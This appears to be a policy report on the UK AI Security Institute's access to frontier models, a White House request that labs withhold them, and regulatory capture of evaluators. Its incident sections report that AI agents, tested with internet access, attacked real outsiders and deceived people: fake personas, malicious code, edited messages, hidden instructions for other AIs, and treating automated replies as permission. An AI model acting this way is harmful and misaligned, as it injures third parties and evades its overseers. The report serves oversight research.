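In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. At Bletchley Park that November, governments and a larger group of companies agreed that both should play a part in testing new models before and after release. These promises didn't specify how early or how extensive the access had to be, so a lab could give AISI priority access to a model already on sale and argue that it had kept its word.

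By early 2024 both sides were dissatisfied. The Financial Times reported in February that companies wanted to know more about UK AISI's tests, including how long they would take and what would happen if AISI found a risk. That same month, AISI announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing. But in April, Politico reported that most of the leading labs had not let the institute test their newest models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a good idea but very hard to do in practice.

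AISI's announcement and Politico's report can both be right, because AISI could have started with one willing lab while the others withheld access. The joint British and American reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, published that November and December, showed that two of the labs had since given access. Britain had passed no law requiring them to. The press criticism may have helped, as may the agreements both companies signed with the American institute in August.

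### The White House request

In 2026 AISI lost access for a different reason: a government asked the labs not to share. US officials had been limiting access to new models since June. The export-control letter took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. By mid-July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the two labs' new models.

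In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. On 9 September, ITPro and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Both presented the decision as Anthropic's.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

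The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The next day, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. The White House and the two labs did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, and neither report explained the change. By then, the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and call for international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

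*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI got its access back after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The actual gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. No published account gives the date of the White House's original request.

### Which models the labs withheld, and why

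Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the reporting clearly shows a lab withheld. Anthropic's launch announcement described it as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. According to Stan, Politico thought Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request. The US government is therefore a more likely cause than a quarrel between Anthropic and AISI, although Anthropic has not publicly explained why it withheld the model. The case is therefore a poor example of a lab ending work with an evaluator it finds too strict.

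Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three other models that the labs had launched on 22 September, two days before the Politico story: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed the link. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it earlier that month, so it had not ended the institute's early access altogether.

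The White House wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the labs were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, it makes some sense to let defenders repair those flaws before more people can use it. But AISI tests models in secret and reports weaknesses to the labs, so giving it a model is very different from releasing the model publicly. British networks also run much of the same software, so their defenders need the same warning.

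Even a policy of testing in America first could leave AISI with little time to test, if American agencies used the first weeks and the lab kept its launch date. AISI has repeatedly said that it had limited time to test before a release. The two governments could avoid this problem by testing at the same time, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

### Would a right of entry help?

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, British factory inspectors can enter a workplace without an invitation at any reasonable time, or at any time if they think the situation may be dangerous. They can take samples, measurements and copies of documents, and require people to answer questions. Intentionally obstructing them is a crime.

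American workplace inspectors have a weaker right. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can insist on a warrant, though inspectors do not need evidence of a particular breach to get one. In both countries, a firm that refuses an inspection can delay it but is unlikely to prevent it.

AISI has nothing similar, and as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, only legislation could change that. A comparable law for AI would let AISI demand an unreleased model, preferably with its safeguards reduced.

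Such a law would have helped more in 2024, when the labs themselves were slow to share, than in September 2026, when a British demand would have conflicted with the wishes of the labs' own government. The labs might have cited a British statute to refuse an informal White House request, but they could hardly have done so if Washington had imposed another export control. The models are also mostly on servers outside Britain, where British inspectors have no right of entry.

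Parliament could instead make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would give AISI more leverage over any lab that wanted British customers. It would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations.

When UK AISI cannot get a closed model, it can still test open-weight models. In July 2026 it reported that two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open-weight models would therefore learn about new cyber abilities several months late, and would learn nothing about the safeguards on the closed models that most people use.

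Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access. They want it to help British companies become trusted AI testers and to do more research on problems such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. Several other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Such work would keep AISI useful during a dispute, but ministers could not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

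### The July 2026 incident

AISI's most serious known testing failure happened between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. Each agent had to break into the simulated network and find a hidden piece of data.

AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the labs' cyber filters, as is usual in such tests. The agents ran on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. OpenAI (2026) added that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

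In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, or involving real outside services, that AISI had not sanctioned:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside services and briefly made attack code reachable from the public internet, but the setup did not work.

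Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five and Sol in one of 35 runs, but these rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the misbehavior came from a single long effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and Sol reused a login credential that another lab's agent had left exposed.

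The human reviewer rejected the malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real harm but admitted that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

### Detection and disclosure

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

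The response was fast, but the agents had been active for up to three days before it began. AISI had general security monitoring but did not monitor the test itself as it ran. The alert was also partly luck, since it came from the way one agent hid its traffic rather than from its attack on the software project.

AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery, and published its report the next day. Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users involved. AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out the scope.

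AISI had to warn strangers that an AI agent had tried to deceive them, so it could hardly have kept the incident secret. But it published far more than the warning required, including a technical report and a list of its own mistakes, which gives it more standing to ask labs to admit their failures. It took six days to tell OpenAI, which is harder to defend, because a lab that hears sooner can check sooner whether the same model has behaved similarly elsewhere.

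### How AISI and the labs divided responsibility

A factory inspector watches the firm's own staff run the machinery, so the firm normally answers for an accident. AISI runs the model itself, on its own computers and with its own instructions, while the lab decides how to train the model and whether to let AISI turn off the filters. Responsibility for the July incident divides roughly like this:

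| Contributing cause | Who controlled it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | AISI | AISI stopped allowing it by default |
| Vague or faulty instructions | AISI | AISI added checks that each task is correct and solvable |
| No live monitoring | AISI | AISI introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test |
| Cyber filters switched off | AISI, with the labs' permission | OpenAI said it would review how it assesses such requests |
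| Models willing to deceive and attack outsiders | The labs, through training | AISI and Anthropic investigated separately |

AISI accepted most of the blame for the test conditions. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task without going out of bounds. AISI's mistakes made the misbehavior possible, but they do not fully explain it. An agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly, and nobody had told any agent to deceive people.

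Private evaluators had similar accidents. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed problems with tests run by Irregular. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a faulty setup gave them access. In one test, the target's made-up name matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. Anthropic found four incidents with the same kind of cause at an outside evaluation partner. In these cases a model could reasonably have treated its target as simulated, so the evaluator's error explains more of the outcome than it does at AISI.

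OpenAI thanked AISI and said it looked forward to working with it further. It also promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access, and arranges monitoring and incident reporting. The length of that list suggests the lab and its testers had left much of this to informal understanding. In its statement, OpenAI attributed the other actions to "another lab", although AISI had named Anthropic.

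### Why the agents did it

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI's own study of the model's behaviour came out together on 23 October. AISI (2026) said that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, but that evaluators also need to understand why a model ignored its limits. Many businesses will give similar agents long, unsupervised tasks.

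AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned, as it had in July, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

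The second finding is more worrying. A model that honestly mistook real people for simulated ones would need better information, but Mythos 5 could give the right answer when asked and still attack, so that alone might not have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that it thought the situation was fake. Otherwise, a model could excuse almost any behaviour by calling the situation a simulation.

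According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two investigations both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they apparently disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the training explanation, so a second investigation by a body that did not train the model is useful.

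### Did the incident change AISI's access?

The incident led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, after completing the first phase of new security measures with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made the three changes it promised in August: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs tests. Some security work remained.

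The evidence that the incident affected what the labs would share is much weaker. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about a month after AISI disclosed the incident, and the White House request became public a few weeks later. Nobody quoted in the reports on the request gave the incident as a reason, though the timing might suggest that American officials no longer trusted AISI with powerful models. The officials spoke of protecting American systems and of a general policy on new models. They had also begun restricting access in June, a month before the agents misbehaved. Officials may have had reasons they did not give, and a record of their discussions could still show that the incident played a part.

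OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that the incident did not damage the labs' trust in AISI. Although one of its models had been involved, OpenAI still gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before the September release. In November, a month after the White House dropped its request, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, again with the cyber safeguards off.

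## Does working closely with labs make evaluators lenient?

Working closely with firms makes some officials more lenient, but studies of banks and nursing homes differ on how often this happens and why. AISI and CAISI have many links to the labs they test, including former lab staff, joint research and parent ministries that want AI companies to grow. But AISI has published findings that reflect badly on labs, and no lab is publicly known to have persuaded either body to soften a result, drop a test or hold back a report.

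### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of capture theory in 1971, writing that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. According to ProMarket, he and the economists who followed him looked for financial causes such as bribes, political donations and jobs.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) discusses a stricter definition of capture, in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. A single lenient decision doesn't meet this definition, and neither does pressure from politicians. Government officials reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, which would count as capture only if labs had brought about the order.

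Capture is hard to prove because people disagree about what the public interest is. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that Citibank's fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. The regulator had helped a firm it supervised, but Kwak notes that the regulator could argue that sparing banks from fifty sets of fee limits would make credit cheaper for everyone.

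### Money and future jobs

Some agencies depend on the firms they oversee for income. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Office of Thrift Supervision collected fees from American savings banks. Kwak calls it perhaps the worst offender of the period, because it seemed to attract these "customers" by promising lax regulation. It let IndyMac backdate new capital so that the bank looked sounder than it was.

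Governments fund AISI and CAISI, so neither needs fees from labs. But both rely on labs to keep giving them models to test, and a lab that can refuse the next test has some of the power of a customer who can go elsewhere.

An official may also go easy on a firm in the hope of working there. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a job offer, unlike a bribe, needs no explicit agreement that a whistleblower or an audit might expose. Officials can see how firms treated their former colleagues and act accordingly without anyone making a promise, so people enforcing ordinary anti-corruption rules have little to find.

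*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) looked for this effect among Australian nursing home inspectors. It found three distinct forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems that particular homes had in meeting the standards, and not being tough. Because these were distinct, an inspector who sympathised with a home was not necessarily soft. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. The other two forms were linked to hoping for an industry job, not to having had one. These results concern inspectors' attitudes, and a sympathetic inspector may still give a home a bad rating.

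Evidence from American banking points against leniency. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large sample of published CVs to trace when federal and state bank regulators joined and left their agencies. They compared two explanations for why banks hire regulators. If regulators earned jobs by being lenient, more of them should leave for banks when enforcement is weak. If banks want people who understand complicated rules, an explanation the paper calls "regulatory schooling", more should leave when enforcement is intense. The data fitted the schooling explanation better.

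Regulatory schooling is only partly reassuring, because it gives officials a reason to make rules complicated. The study also cannot show whether a particular examiner was lenient with a particular bank, because it compares whole states over time.

A firm may benefit from hiring a former regulator even if that person was strict in office. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, examined the careers of 1.9 million people in top positions at 373,011 American firms. One in three public companies employed a former regulator, and firms tended to hire one when regulation increased or around the time of a fine. Firms more prone to cheating were fined less often after such a hire. The former regulators may have taught these firms to obey the rules or to avoid getting caught, or they may have influenced their old colleagues. In AI testing, the officials who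 stay therefore matter as much as those who leave, because they may soon be negotiating with a former boss.

### The same bank under two regulators

The best evidence that some regulators are more lenient than others comes from American banking, where the law requires state and federal supervisors to take turns examining many banks on a fixed schedule. The turns don't depend on the bank's choice or condition, so a consistent difference between state and federal ratings must come from the examiners.

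*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared these ratings. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly undid this by upgrading more often. Banks reported worse loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge. The leniency seems to have been harmful, because where state examiners were more lenient, more banks failed and fewer repaid government assistance.

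The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were more lenient because they wanted jobs in banks. Some of the difference arose because state agencies had fewer resources. The two sets of examiners also gave different weight to the local economy. A state official who worries that a downgrade will reduce lending in a struggling town may be lenient without wanting anything from the bank.

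National AI evaluators could face a similar temptation. A government that sees its AI companies as a source of growth, or as an advantage over China, may not want its evaluators to damage them.

### Information, identity and status

Officials may also rely on a firm because they cannot get the information they need elsewhere. Kwak cites two versions of this problem. In one, the agency depends on information from the firm and cannot examine it sceptically. In the other, which the law professor Wendy Wagner calls "information capture", firms overwhelm the agency with complicated material that it is legally obliged to consider. AI evaluators are closer to the first case, because they rely on labs for much of what they know about a model.

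Kwak writes mainly about "cultural capture", in which officials come to see things as the industry does without getting anything in return. Officials are more likely to accept an argument from someone they regard as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social circle. Often one person fits all three descriptions, such as a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school as the official, earns several times as much, and has children at the same school as the official's.

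Kwak's evidence for these tendencies comes mostly from experiments on people who were not regulators. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another, experimenters labelled some people "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

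These experiments show that group membership and status affect how people treat each other, but not how strongly those factors affect a trained official who has to justify a decision in writing.

A story from 2010 suggests that bank examiners could identify strongly with the firms they supervised. Staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank, where an executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's federal regulator, which had staff based there. He thought the employee was one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the employee replied.

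Identity can also make officials stricter. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which probably attracts people who already want to protect the environment. AISI may attract people who worry about dangerous AI, and that should make them less willing to overlook a bad result.

But labs employ many people with the same worries. An AISI tester may have little sympathy for a lab's sales staff and still trust its safety team, whose members read the same papers and go to the same conferences. The tester might then probe the model hard but too readily accept the team's assurance that its safeguards will work. A lab with a good reputation for safety would benefit most from this trust.

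Kwak concedes that proving cultural capture decided an outcome will usually be impossible, because officials nearly always have a respectable reason for their beliefs. He later told ProMarket that he thought cultural capture had become less common.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The best-documented case of officials deferring to a firm they work alongside is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest American banks. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, told the Senate that William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, telephoned him in late spring 2009 to commission a study of systemic risk (Beim, 2014). Beim had already advised the New York Fed on how to examine banks.

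Beim's report described a culture too risk-averse to respond quickly. It also said a number of people thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks", which made them less aggressive in finding and following up problems. A footnote quoted a supervisor who had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim said senior officers asked him to remove the quotation but gave no argument for doing so, and he refused.

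Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed after that report to examine Goldman Sachs, and lost the job within seven months. She sued, alleging that her bosses fired her for refusing to withdraw a negative finding about Goldman. A judge threw out the case because the facts did not fit the law she had relied on, and did not rule on whether her allegation was true. ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed* revealed that she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations.

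Some of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman would hold some shares for a few years for a fee and then return them, which would help Santander announce that it had met a capital requirement six months early. In ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, a senior New York Fed official calls this "basically window dressing". The examiners questioned Goldman about the deal but did not stop it. According to Fortune's *How Wall Street defies regulation* (2014), they mainly congratulated themselves on how thoroughly they had tested the bank.

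The New York Fed rejected the allegations. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and that Segarra had applied to work there three times without success. Her motives matter little here, because the recordings preserve what officials said at the time. They are good evidence that examiners could see a problem clearly and still do very little about it. They do not show why the examiners did so little, and the deal may have been legal.

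AISI also works closely with labs, with weekly meetings in one project and daily contact at times in another. But its testers work with several labs and run most tests on AISI's own systems, so they have less reason to identify with a single firm than a bank examiner with a desk inside the bank.

### Staff who move between labs and institutes

AISI hired people from frontier labs from the start. In February 2024 it announced that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce that became AISI, had invested in AI start-ups and agreed to sell his stakes in companies building the most general models.

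The American institute also recruited from frontier labs. Paul Christiano, who ran its AI safety work from 2024, had led research at OpenAI, and Collin Burns, who was director for four days, came from Anthropic.

People have also moved in the other direction. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Later that year Rishi Sunak, who had launched AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft. By then he had been out of office for more than a year and had no part in AISI's tests.

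Before Kelly moved to Anthropic, she ran the institute that tested its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in 2024. In a joint report with AISI that November, the institute wrote that testers could get round the model's safeguards. If the prospect of a job at Anthropic had softened the institute's work, it would probably have left that finding out or played it down. One report cannot show what the institute decided not to test, but the published finding is evidence against the simplest kind of leniency.

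The nursing home results suggest that where an institute's staff hope to work next deserves closer attention than where they worked before. Labs pay far more than governments, and few other employers need someone who knows how to test a frontier model, so a young evaluator may expect to apply to one of the tested companies within a few years. It is less clear what behaviour would impress a lab. Finding a serious flaw demonstrates a skill that a lab's own security team needs, so ambition could make an evaluator more thorough. Ambition is more likely to cause leniency when the findings would embarrass the company and point to nothing it can fix.

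### Research partnerships with the labs

AISI also does research with companies whose models it tests. When Google DeepMind announced its research memorandum with AISI in December 2025, it said the two would share models, data and ideas and publish papers together on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning. AISI's May 2026 partnership with Microsoft includes research on how society can withstand harm from AI.

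Some lab money goes to research that AISI organises. Anthropic was one of the first backers of the Alignment Project, an AISI-led fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and supported 60 projects. The grants go to outside researchers, so AISI's salaries do not depend on them, but a quarrel with a backer could shrink the fund.

Joint research gives evaluators reasons to be lenient, because they may come to see the lab's researchers as colleagues and they need the lab's goodwill to finish the work. But AISI would find it hard to study some questions without a lab's help, and the results are sometimes unwelcome to the lab. For example, AISI's 2025 work with Anthropic on tampering with training data was bad news for every lab.

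AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 allows a rough check for favouritism. Several posts cover particular OpenAI and Anthropic models, some critically. No title or summary names a model from Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although the list includes posts about formal partnerships with both. This pattern is consistent with favouritism but is weak evidence of it, because Anthropic and OpenAI made the models that did best in AISI's published hacking tests, which gave AISI more reason to write about them. AISI also reported in detail on an Anthropic model's attacks on real people, even though Anthropic was a research partner too.

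### Ministries that want AI investment

AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is also responsible for attracting AI companies to Britain. On the day it renamed AISI in February 2025, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In July 2025 the department signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British computing infrastructure and closer work with AISI. The same ministers may therefore want a company's investment while receiving AISI's warnings about that company's models.

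This resembles the position of the state bank examiners, who gave more weight to the local economy. If AISI's leaders expected a harsh report to disrupt an investment announcement, they might delay it without any order from a minister. Nothing public suggests that they have done so.

CAISI's position is more awkward, because its mandate combines testing with promoting American industry. Its parent, the Commerce Department, also runs a programme to promote American AI exports. Two of the models that CAISI publicly assessed in 2026, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were Chinese. A joint assessment with AISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking.

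An agency that wanted to help American labs would be happy to publish that result, but the result may also be true, and AISI put its name to it. Evaluators can download open Chinese models and test them without signing a confidentiality agreement, which makes those models easier to write about. The Commerce Department also forced two Anthropic models offline, which shows that an agency promoting an industry can still treat a company in it harshly.

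### Findings that a lenient evaluator would have left out

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are the strongest evidence against the idea that close work has made it lenient. AISI used its early access to look for something OpenAI would not have wanted to find: attacks on outside software projects during a simulated hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) compares Astra with two earlier OpenAI models, all tested in simulation:

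| Model | Share of simulated runs with a completed attack on an outside project |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None, in a smaller set of runs |

*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical attack, in which Astra wrote malicious code and invented people to submit it for review. Sometimes it made harmless contributions first to win trust. In some runs it argued against security reviewers who had spotted the danger.

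AISI also tested whether clearer instructions would reduce attacks. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke one, it told the model more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, but the only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this message as approval, even after noting that no human had written it.

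Astra may have recognised the simulation, so the rates do not predict how often it would attack real projects. The comparison was still awkward for OpenAI, which had called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had already published a different figure from AISI, 60 of 499 runs (about 12%), in the system card it released with the model. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at that point, and the two figures may come from different scenarios or different definitions of an attack, so the difference does not necessarily mean that someone toned down the earlier figure. The card also quoted AISI's finding that Astra sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. OpenAI therefore disclosed the problem, although its card did not say that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors.

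Other AISI publications fit the same pattern. In February 2026, AISI described an automated way to bypass the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems. When it reported its own testing accident in August, the labs also received publicity. Axios ran the story under the headline *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), though AISI's mistakes had helped cause the incident.

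AISI also reports favourable results, as a reliable evaluator should. For example, it told OpenAI that it found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in its tests of that behaviour.

All this evidence comes from what AISI chose to publish. It shows that AISI can criticise labs it works with, but not how often it has decided against doing so.

### The case for hiring from the labs

Strict limits on hiring from labs could leave governments with evaluators who are independent but miss dangerous capabilities. People learn how to get the best performance out of a frontier model mostly by working with one, and until recently few places outside the labs offered that experience. An evaluator who lacks it may give up too early and report that a dangerous model is safe, which would benefit the lab as much as a deliberate favour would.

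Evidence on American drug inspectors gives some support to this argument. Inspectors with recent practice or the right specialist training found serious breaches more often. De Chiara and Schwarz also warn that closing the revolving door can create new inefficiencies even if it ends capture. One likely problem is recruitment, because a talented researcher may refuse a government job that rules out working for a lab afterwards.

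The argument is stronger for hiring people from labs than for letting them go back. A former lab researcher brings knowledge that a government cannot easily get elsewhere, but an evaluator who leaves for a lab takes knowledge of the government's methods to a company it tests. The argument has also weakened because AISI, which has been testing frontier models since 2024, can now train some of its own experts. Those experts will still need regular access to new models, which only the labs can provide before release.

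### What would show capture

Three kinds of event would be much better evidence of capture than a list of former employers. Each also has innocent versions.

The first is a lab getting an evaluator to soften a finding. Labs see results before publication and should correct factual errors, so a changed draft is not suspicious in itself, but a conclusion made milder without new evidence would be. Beim's experience at the New York Fed is a good example, because the officers who wanted the quotation removed did not claim it was wrong. AISI drafts parts of its reports before it has the model, so comparing those drafts with the final versions would make unexplained changes easier to spot.

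An evaluator might also drop a test because a lab objected to it. AISI stopped studying bias in 2025, but that was a government decision that applied to every company. It would be more worrying if AISI skipped a test for one lab but not for others, especially a test that the lab's earlier models had done badly on.

Finally, a lab might ask an evaluator to delay publication. A delay protects the public if it gives the lab time to repair a weakness, but only the lab benefits from holding results until after a product launch or share sale. AISI published its comparison of Astra with older models 25 days after Astra's release. OpenAI had disclosed the main problem on the first day, so the delay gave it little advantage, and there is no sign that OpenAI asked for one.

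AISI and its American counterpart have not published a joint pre-release report on an American lab's model since December 2024. This is probably the most suspicious gap in the public record, because in those reports the evaluators stated their criticisms in their own words. A change of government in Washington and the growing secrecy around dangerous capabilities could explain the gap just as well as a lab asking for the reports to stop. Emails or minutes showing such a request would settle the matter.

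Statistics are unlikely to settle this question. Agarwal and colleagues could detect leniency because two sets of examiners had rated the same banks over many years. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, and AISI and CAISI rarely publish separate verdicts on the same model. Outsiders will learn more about whether either body has become lenient from the records of a few disputed tests, or from what evaluators say when they can speak freely.

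## Which arrangements keep evaluators independent?

Auditors report more honestly when the firms they check neither choose nor pay them, and when somebody else repeats part of their work. A randomised trial in India provides good evidence for this. There is weaker evidence for rotating inspectors, giving outside groups a role, or relying on pressure from other firms. AISI and CAISI do not depend on labs for fees, but labs still decide whether to hand over an unreleased model, and the White House has reportedly limited what CAISI may publish.

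### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the scheme had other safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed a false report. Some reports still cost only 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than it cost to take the required measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

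Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half of the plants at random to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
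|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of them without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

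Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that were under the old system. They found that 29% of audits there had falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the arrangement, not from hiring more honest auditors.

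About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Where no regulator can act on a bad report, as with AISI, better auditing might produce more accurate findings without changing what firms do.

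The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency even if somebody checked a few readings. The changes were also expensive, because the fee was almost double what plants had been paying and the repeat measurements cost extra.

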